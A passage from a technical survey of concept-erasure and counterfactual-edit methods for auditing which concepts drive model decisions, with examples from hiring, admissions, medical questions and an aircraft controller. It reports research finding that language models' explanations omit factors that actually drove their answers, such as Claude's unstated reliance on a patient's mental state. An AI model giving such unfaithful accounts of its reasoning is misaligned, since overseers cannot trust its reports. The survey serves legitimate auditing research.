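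The goal was to keep gender information where it is part of a word's meaning. A model using ordinary word vectors gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". Deleting the gender direction from the vectors lowered that probability to 16%.

Dev and colleagues tested both aims with pairs of sentences. A model should answer "neutral" when asked whether a doctor buying a bagel implies that a woman bought one. It should still recognise that a lady is a woman and not a man. These are the percentages of correct answers with GloVe word vectors:

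| Method | Stereotype pairs | Valid implications | Valid contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| Deleting the gender direction | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

OSCaR reduced stereotyping slightly more than a single deletion did and lost less valid information, although its score on contradictions still fell by 13 points. INLP reduced stereotyping the most but also lost the most valid information.

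OSCaR is less useful for finding out whether a model relies on gender, because it leaves gender in the vectors. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising such methods, notes that OSCaR makes the concepts perpendicular as a whole but doesn't remove every association between them. In the hiring example, the directions that store gender and profession are already perpendicular, so OSCaR would have nothing to rotate, even though the two concepts agree for 80% of applicants.

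### Estimating both concepts together

Perpendicular directions can still help an experimenter find the right direction to delete. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fit two logistic regressions at once, one for the target concept and one for the control concept, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular. They then delete the control concept's direction from a working copy of the data and refit both regressions, repeating this until they find no more directions for the control concept. This gives a cleaner estimate of the target's direction, which they delete from the real representation before looking for the next target direction.

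A direction must pass two statistical tests before the method deletes it. It must predict the target concept better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the control concept. INLP applies only the first test.

The second test changes the result in the hiring example. The two regressions give (1, 0) for gender and (0, 1) for profession, and the method deletes the gender direction. This leaves P, which still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so INLP would delete it in the next round. Joint estimation keeps P because it predicts profession perfectly. Scorer 1's output then stays the same and scorer 2's changes by 0.6, which are the correct results.

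For a test on real data, Holstege and colleagues trained models on three datasets with a correlation of 90% and tested them on data with no correlation. In Waterbirds the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the target concept is the background. In CelebA the task is to detect blond hair and the target concept is sex. In MultiNLI, the sentence-contradiction task from earlier, the target concept is a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The table gives accuracy on whichever combination of task label and target concept did worst:

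| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 72.40 | 55.32 | 49.70 |
| INLP | 71.80 | 57.40 | 48.13 |
| LEACE | 61.11 | 59.64 | 67.63 |
| Joint estimation | 87.77 | 74.36 | 63.42 |

On Waterbirds, LEACE left the worst group further behind the others than it was without any removal. That group was landbirds on land, the usual combination, which the classifier recognised 61% of the time, compared with 91% for landbirds on water. The same reversal put female nurses behind male ones. After joint estimation, accuracy differed by only about three points among the four groups.

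LEACE did better than joint estimation on MultiNLI, where the classifier still relied on the exclamation marks after joint estimation. Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT's fine-tuning had mixed the two concepts.

They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test with a clean classifier, trained only on sentences without the exclamation marks. Joint estimation was the only method that caused no loss of accuracy, which is the result an auditor wants for scorer 1. But an eraser that removed nothing would also cause no loss, and the other MultiNLI results suggest that joint estimation left part of the target in place. The method needs a test on a model that does use the concept, with a known effect to recover.

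### Perpendicular concept vectors

With many concepts, an experimenter can apply the same idea to all of them at once. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for concepts such as "beard" or "necktie". Vectors for correlated concepts tend to point in similar directions. To separate them, Erogullari and colleagues train all the vectors together and add a penalty equal to the sum of the squared entries of

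CCᵀ − I,

where each row of C is one concept vector and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular.

On images of faces and synthetic birds, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without their concept nearly as well as before. Separation worsened for some concepts, and among the face attributes it worsened most for "young". If the penalty is too strong, the vectors remain perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts.

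Erogullari and colleagues also measured the side effects of deletion. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a model would learn to use it. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Deleting the original timestamp vector made the model slightly more robust to timestamps but clearly less accurate on clean photographs. Deleting the perpendicular vector gave good results on both measures. However, the clean photographs contain no boxes, so the accuracy figures show that the deletion preserved features useful for recognising blond hair but don't show whether it preserved the box.

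In the hiring example, the original gender vector is the covariance (1, 0.6), the same direction that mean projection deletes. The best-fitting pair of perpendicular unit vectors is exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1), so this method would give the right answer for both scorers. This result depends on the representation encoding the two concepts equally strongly. If the encoder stored profession twice as strongly, as (G, 2P), the new gender vector would still slant about 11 degrees towards profession. Deleting it would change scorer 1's output by about 0.12 on average, which is much closer than 0.6 to the correct value of zero.

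### MANCE: edits that stay near natural representations

All of these methods require the experimenter to name the concepts to protect, but other nonlinear erasers do not. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping more dimensions preserves more information but makes the erasure less complete. Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE to limit damage by keeping edits close to the *manifold*, a thin, curved region of the space that they assume contains the representations of real texts. They also assume that edits close to this region are less likely to harm other concepts.

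MANCE edits each representation in up to 60 small rounds:

1. It trains a nonlinear probe for the target concept and finds the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
2. It finds the nearest unedited representations and calculates the main directions in which they vary.
3. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies within those main directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation.
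4. It reduces the component of the representation along the resulting direction, moving at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the variances of the two groups differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE++ on 13 language models with the *Bias in Bios* dataset, removing gender information and measuring profession accuracy. When they allowed profession accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of a new nonlinear gender probe to chance on 3 of the models. With a limit of five points, it did so on 12. The strongest earlier method, Obliviator by Akbari and colleagues, did so on none of the models within either limit.

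Staying near natural representations seems to matter. Across 39 combinations of models and concepts, a version without that restriction left the gender, safety or sycophancy probe 10 points above chance on average when the limit was five points, and it exceeded the limit in 7 cases. MANCE++ brought the probe to chance on average and exceeded the limit once. MANCE++ is slower, taking about eight minutes per model and concept on one GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

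Correlated concepts were still harder to protect. On photographs of faces, Avitan and colleagues removed each of 40 attributes in turn and checked either the five attributes least correlated with it or the five most correlated. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ had a usable result for 39 of the 40 attributes when they checked the least correlated ones, but for only 19 when they checked the most correlated.

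The hiring example suggests a reason. Gender and profession vary together in natural data, so an edit that follows the data's main directions also tends to follow the correlation between the two concepts. If the neighbours include all four kinds of applicant in their usual proportions, and the probe has found the correct direction, (1, 0), Step 3 turns that direction about 18 degrees towards profession. Real neighbourhoods are more local, so the tilt may be smaller, but restricting edits to natural ones does not reliably prevent it.

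The preservation figures are also weaker evidence for an auditor than they look, because they come from the accuracy of profession probes, which can miss damage like the change LEACE makes to scorer 1. Kumar and colleagues' check with a frozen clean classifier would be a stricter test.

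## Deleting, replacing and jointly changing concepts in model decisions

An auditor can edit the text instead of the representation. She changes "Sara" to "Dan" throughout a biography, runs the unmodified model on both versions and compares the scores. This test doesn't require finding the direction that stores gender, and it works even on commercial models whose internals are secret. CausaLM used such edits only to check its estimates, but an auditor can also use them on their own to measure a concept's effect.

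### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether language models' explanations of their answers name the concepts that influenced those answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. None of its explanations mentioned gender, but it chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100.

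They define the effect of a concept as the change in the model's answers when someone changes that concept and keeps everything else in the question the same. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) the probability after the edit, the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ_y p′(y) log [p′(y)/p(y)],

averaged over the alternative values of the concept. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and about 0.42 (with natural logarithms) for the swap in the nursing example. Like CausaLM's estimate, it has no sign.

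This is a direct effect for a single question. Matton and colleagues considered using total effects, but they expect an explanation to mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not concepts that only influenced other concepts. They also assume that each concept can change while the others stay fixed.

GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, suggested other values for them and rewrote the question. The model under study then answered each version 50 times. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate of each concept's effect, a statistical model pooled information across similar concepts. The *faithfulness* score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason.

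| Model | 30 questions about social stereotypes | 30 medical exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is large. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-4o on the stereotype questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86, so the models could easily rank differently on other questions.

### Deletion versus replacement

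GPT-4o edited the stereotype questions either by deleting a concept or by swapping its values between the two people described, and the two edits could produce very different results. One question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. Given the original question, GPT-4o usually declined to answer and picked the woman only 8% of the time. With race and gender deleted, it picked the person asking about prices 95% of the time. With the identities swapped, so that a Black man was asking about prices, it picked him more than twice as often as it had picked the woman.

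Deleting race and gender from the question showed that GPT-4o declines to answer partly because the question mentions them, which is probably a result of safety training. Replacing them showed that its answer also depends on *which* race and gender the person has. An auditor who only deleted them would find a large effect and could mistake most of it for prejudice.

Deletion can also fail to remove the concept. Matton and colleagues give the example of a question that states a person's race and name. If the two were correlated in the training data, the model may still infer race from the name after the stated race is deleted. Replacement is less vulnerable to this because the edited text supplies a new value, which the model can use instead of inferring one from the name.

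Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added small cultural details to 100 anonymised résumés to create 4,000 variants. Language models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models also favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

In the hiring example, suppose a model computes scorer 2, P − 0.6G, and replaces a missing gender with its best estimate from profession, 0.6P. Deleting gender from the biography then changes the score to 0.64P. The average change is 0.38 instead of the correct 0.6, the same underestimate as with CausaLM's refitted head. If gender and profession agreed for 95% of applicants, the average change would be only 0.11, although the model would penalise women just as much. Replacing "woman" with "man" raises the score by 1.2 whatever the correlation.

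Deleting gender from a text tends to remove too little, because the model can still infer gender from the clues that remain. Erasing gender from a representation removes those clues, but it tends to remove too much, because some information about profession is lost with them.

Replacing a concept can introduce conflicting signals. For example, if researchers change a stated race from Black to White but keep the name, the model may discount the new race. Some concepts also have no obvious replacement. Matton and colleagues only deleted concepts in the medical questions because the importance of a small change in a clinical measurement is hard to judge.

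### The patient with anorexia

One medical question shows what can go wrong. A 19-year-old woman collapses during cheerleading practice, with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. At the hospital she is alert and oriented, and staff note that she is anorexic. She insists that she is fat and refuses further fluids and later her meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, in-patient psychiatric therapy, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

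These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Deleted concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert and oriented | 0.32 | 0 |
| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0 |
| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100 |
| Belief that she is fat | 0.07 | 100 |
| Anorexia | 0.04 | 100 |

Without the statement that the patient was alert and oriented, Claude's most frequent answer changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient therapy. That change may be medically sensible, but none of Claude's explanations gave her mental state as a reason. A reader would conclude from them that her vital signs affected the answer and her mental state didn't.

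The last row is harder to believe because, by this measure, the patient's age mattered more than twice as much as her anorexia in a question about how to treat anorexia. Matton and colleagues suspect that the deletion failed. A model can still infer the diagnosis from a patient who refuses meals and believes that she is fat. It can also infer that belief from her refusal to eat, which might explain the low figure for the belief.

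This also affects the faithfulness score, because Claude's explanations always cite anorexia, and those citations look unfounded if the deletion hides anorexia's effect. Claude scored −0.27 on this question, and some of that is probably measurement error. The finding about her mental state is more secure, since a failed deletion is more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

Edits can also change too much. When Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions of each type, they found errors in 6% of the stereotype questions and 10% of the medical ones. Other concepts are much harder to edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an attempt to vary the length of résumés by adding bullet points to each job or cutting its description to one sentence. Only 10% of the edited pairs passed a quality check, because the short versions also lost information that an employer would need.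 Of the edits that changed the prestige of an applicant's school, 55% passed.

### Removing race and gender from hiring and admission models

Text edits can also test whether removing a concept from a model's representation has worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models the same real résumés under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the applicant. When the prompt included details such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants, even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate.

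Both members of each pair had the same work history, so it could not have caused these gaps. The gaps are therefore direct effects of the name and pronouns, not total effects of race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models. They found directions for race and gender by comparing average representations on a separate set of synthetic scenarios, and moved every representation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points. The scenarios were designed so that comparisons vary only race or gender, which should limit how much the directions overlap with profession.

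The paired résumés are also a good check for such a tilt. If LEACE had turned scorer 1 into P − 0.6G, women would have scored 1.2 points below men with the same résumé. But the test would miss an edit that removed work experience along with gender, because both résumés in each pair would get the same score.

Karvonen and Marks checked for wider damage by measuring accuracy on a general-knowledge exam, which fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the average rate at which the models accepted applicants. In the realistic setting, that rate rose by 13.5 points for Gemma 3 12B, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But an edit that only brought every group to a common rate somewhere between the old ones should have moved the average by no more than about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, that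 limit would be only 12 points, so the edit probably changed something else too.

In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured members of the Black colleges' networks. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, but acknowledge that prestige, region and academic focus could still contribute. Their best evidence that the models responded to race is that removing the race direction reduced the gap. This removal argument is fairly persuasive here because the direction came from scenarios about something else, but the direction could still contain whatever the models associate with both Black names and the Black colleges.

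Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used invented applicants to avoid correlations between race and qualifications. They drew each applicant's grades, activities and recommendation letters at random, regardless of race, and signalled race only through the name. The small model Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Because qualifications were independent of race, this gap is also a direct effect.

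To find where the model stores race, they used *distributed alignment search*. This method copies the part of one applicant's representation that lies in a candidate subspace into another applicant's representation. Training adjusts the subspace until the model's decision matches the one it makes when the second applicant is given the first one's name. The two applicants can have different qualifications, so a subspace that also encodes grades would transfer those too, and the decisions would not match.

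In the hiring example, this method would find a subspace that gives the correct direct effect for both scorers. But training the subspace requires the model's answers to texts with swapped names, which already reveal the direct effect. The subspace adds information about where the effect arises and a way to reduce it.

Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of reducing racial bias. They either replaced each applicant's component in the 500-dimensional subspace with the average or deleted the component. Their bias score measures how much decisions vary by race among applicants with the same qualifications, from 0 (not at all) to 50.

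| Edit to Gemma 2B | Bias score, admissions | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Bias score, hiring | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average the race component | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Delete the race component | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0 | −64.4 |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size | 0 | −55.4 | 0 | −64.4 |

In all three cases with a score of 0, the model rejected everyone, so the scores are not evidence of fairness. Deleting 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions is a drastic edit, whatever those dimensions contain. Karvonen and Marks had a similar problem when they set the race and gender directions to zero in the Gemma 3 models, which then stopped giving valid answers. In a representation, as in a text, substituting a typical value can be safer than deleting the value, because the rest of the network may never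 normally receive a zero there.

The race subspace also depended on the prompt. When the same applicant profiles appeared as bulleted lists, averaging the race component cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%.

All these studies assign a name to a résumé regardless of what is in it. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) object in *PopResume* that this destroys the natural relationships between race, gender and careers, so researchers cannot trace how those relationships affect hiring. They used US population statistics to generate 60,800 résumés in which education and experience vary with gender and race as they do among real workers. They estimate a total effect from the scores a model gives these résumés, then divide it into a direct part, a part that runs through qualifications and a part that runs through names and addresses.

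If gender influences profession, it has a total effect of 1.2 on scorer 1, which this approach would detect but swapping names would miss. The approach depends on stronger assumptions, including that the statistics reflect causes and that no hidden factor distorts the comparison. Yu and colleagues treat the name as a mediator, so the effect of swapping "Sara" for "Dan" is *indirect* in their terminology but direct in Karvonen and Marks's.

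### The factorial design

Single edits can miss effects that depend on two concepts together. A *factorial design* tests every combination: the auditor changes gender alone, profession alone and then both. The joint contribution is whatever the two separate changes fail to explain:

joint contribution = effect of both − effect of gender alone − effect of profession alone.

Starting from a man who is not a nurse, the three scorers from the earlier sections give these results:

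| Change in score | Scorer 1: P | Scorer 2: P − 0.6G | Interaction scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender alone | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Profession alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Joint contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The interaction scorer gives a higher score only to female nurses, so neither change alone affects the score of a man in another job. If the auditor had started from a female nurse, each change alone would have lowered the score by 1, and so would both together, so each concept would appear to explain the entire effect.

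The same design would help with the anorexia question. If the model can infer the diagnosis from either the staff's note or the patient's behaviour, deleting one changes little, but deleting both may change the answer. Matton and colleagues plan to add joint edits of this kind. They already have an accidental one from the drug question, where GPT-4o also changed gender when asked to change race. The effect was 0.51 for gender alone and 1.24 for race and gender together. Without an edit to race alone, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to race. Subtracting 0.51 from 1.24 would not isolate the effect of race, because divergences don't add up as differences in scores do.

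The design measures direct effects. To get the total effect, the auditor also needs to know how gender changes profession.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used a factorial design to study salary estimates. They wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top and in the words describing the applicant. For example, the female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five language models, each prompted both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert, estimated salaries that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

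On 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue separately in four models. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role but only one in the expert role. Where these cues had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

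So an auditor who changed only names and pronouns would in many cases see half the gap or less. But the rest of the gap is not clearly gender bias. A technical lead and a people manager do different jobs, and an employer might pay them differently regardless of gender. Keita and colleagues also had a language model write most of the descriptions and did not check with people how masculine or feminine they sound.

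A factorial design needs a sensible text for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept. The anorexia question has nine concepts, which makes 512 versions and 25,600 answers at 50 per version. Testing only pairs reduces the joint edits to 36, but it would miss the influence of a diagnosis that the model can infer from any of three clues, because removing two still leaves the third.

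Some combinations are also unnatural. Suppose every nurse were a woman and everyone else were a man. A scorer that used only profession and one that used only gender would then agree on every real applicant. The factorial design could still tell them apart, but only by their scores for people who don't exist. A real model might also react to odd text, for example by taking a point off any biography in which gender and profession don't match the stereotype. The auditor would then find equal penalties for women outside nursing and men in nursing. In the hiring example this would harm a fifth of the applicants, but it would harm nobody if no such people applied. The auditor should therefore report the four scores separately and give the share of real applicants in each group.

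### Matched examples in an aircraft controller

Another way to avoid strange texts is to combine parts of representations from real inputs. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, did this with a controller that outputs pitch and roll commands to fly a simulated aircraft behind another. They labelled each situation with concepts from pilots' vocabulary, as either lead pursuit or lag pursuit and as either climb or dive.

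Their network, CCW-Net, leaves the original controller frozen and adds new layers. One part turns the controller's representation into four vectors, or *slots*, one for each concept. A new head calculates the commands from the slots alone. Training pushes a slot's length towards 0 when its concept is absent and towards 1 when it is present, while the slot's direction can encode how the concept appears, perhaps how steep a climb is. Additional training terms penalise the network if absent concepts affect the commands.

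Their evaluation adapts *interventional indirect effects*, which the statisticians Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel introduced for cases with several mediators. Instead of the job that a particular woman would have had as a man, an interventional effect gives her one drawn at random from the jobs of comparable men, so it avoids the untestable cross-world assumption. With several mediators,

total effect = direct effect + the sum of the indirect effects + a remainder,

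where the remainder covers interactions among the mediators. The slots are the mediators in CCW-Net, and the direct effect is 0 because the head receives nothing else.

The estimator works as follows:

1. It takes two groups of test situations whose labels differ by one swap, such as lead pursuit with climb and lead pursuit with dive.
2. For each test situation, it draws similar situations from both groups, choosing closer matches more often.
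3. It fills the slots with vectors from the first group's matches, then switches them to vectors from the second group's matches and records how far the commands move at each step. The climb and dive slots switch together, so no combination is climbing and diving at once.
4. It averages the results over every order in which the slots could switch. This average is known as the Shapley value.

Rountree and colleagues calculate a slot's share from the comparisons in which that slot's own label stays the same. The lead-pursuit slot's share therefore reflects how much that slot moves the commands when a climb becomes a dive. They then add up the shares of the slots whose concepts are present, and ideally the sum is close to 100%.

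| Network | Share carried by slots for present concepts (%) |
| --- | --- |
| CCW-Net | 94.5 ± 2.2 |
| CCW-Net without the additional training terms | 88.1 ± 4.3 |
| CW-Net, an earlier design | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| iVAE, a method for separating concepts | 47.6 ± 2.4 |

Two of the four concepts are always present, so an evenly spread effect would give 50%. CW-Net scored no better than that, although it identified the type of pursuit 91% of the time and climb or dive 98% of the time. iVAE had a perfect score on a standard measure of how well a representation separates concepts. Neither good predictions nor good separation guaranteed that the output depended on the right slots. In a separate test of CCW-Net, mislabelling 10% of the training data reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed accuracy on the concepts.

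However, a network can have a high share even if its slots contain information about other concepts. Suppose a hiring score differs between female and male nurses, and the difference comes through the "nurse" slot. That slot must contain some information about gender, or about something that differs between male and female nurses. The measure would still count this change in the network's favour because the concept "nurse" is present. It penalises influence from *absent* concepts, whose slots CCW-Net's design already shrinks to almost nothing. This is probably why the network scored 88% even without the additional training terms.

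The estimates also depend on both groups containing situations similar to each test case. If there are none within a set distance, the estimator uses the nearest one, which may not be very similar. In the hiring example, this would become a problem if almost all nurses were women. The list of concepts must also include the main factors behind the output. When Rountree and colleagues left out one of the four concepts, the share fell to between 80% and 95%, depending on which one.

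The standard assumption that no hidden factor influences both the slots and the commands holds automatically inside CCW-Net, because its commands depend only on the slots, but it holds only there. Rountree and colleagues trained the network's head to produce the right commands, and it may reach them in a different way from the original controller. Their results therefore describe how CCW-Net uses its slots. An auditor would need a different experiment to learn how the original controller makes its decisions.
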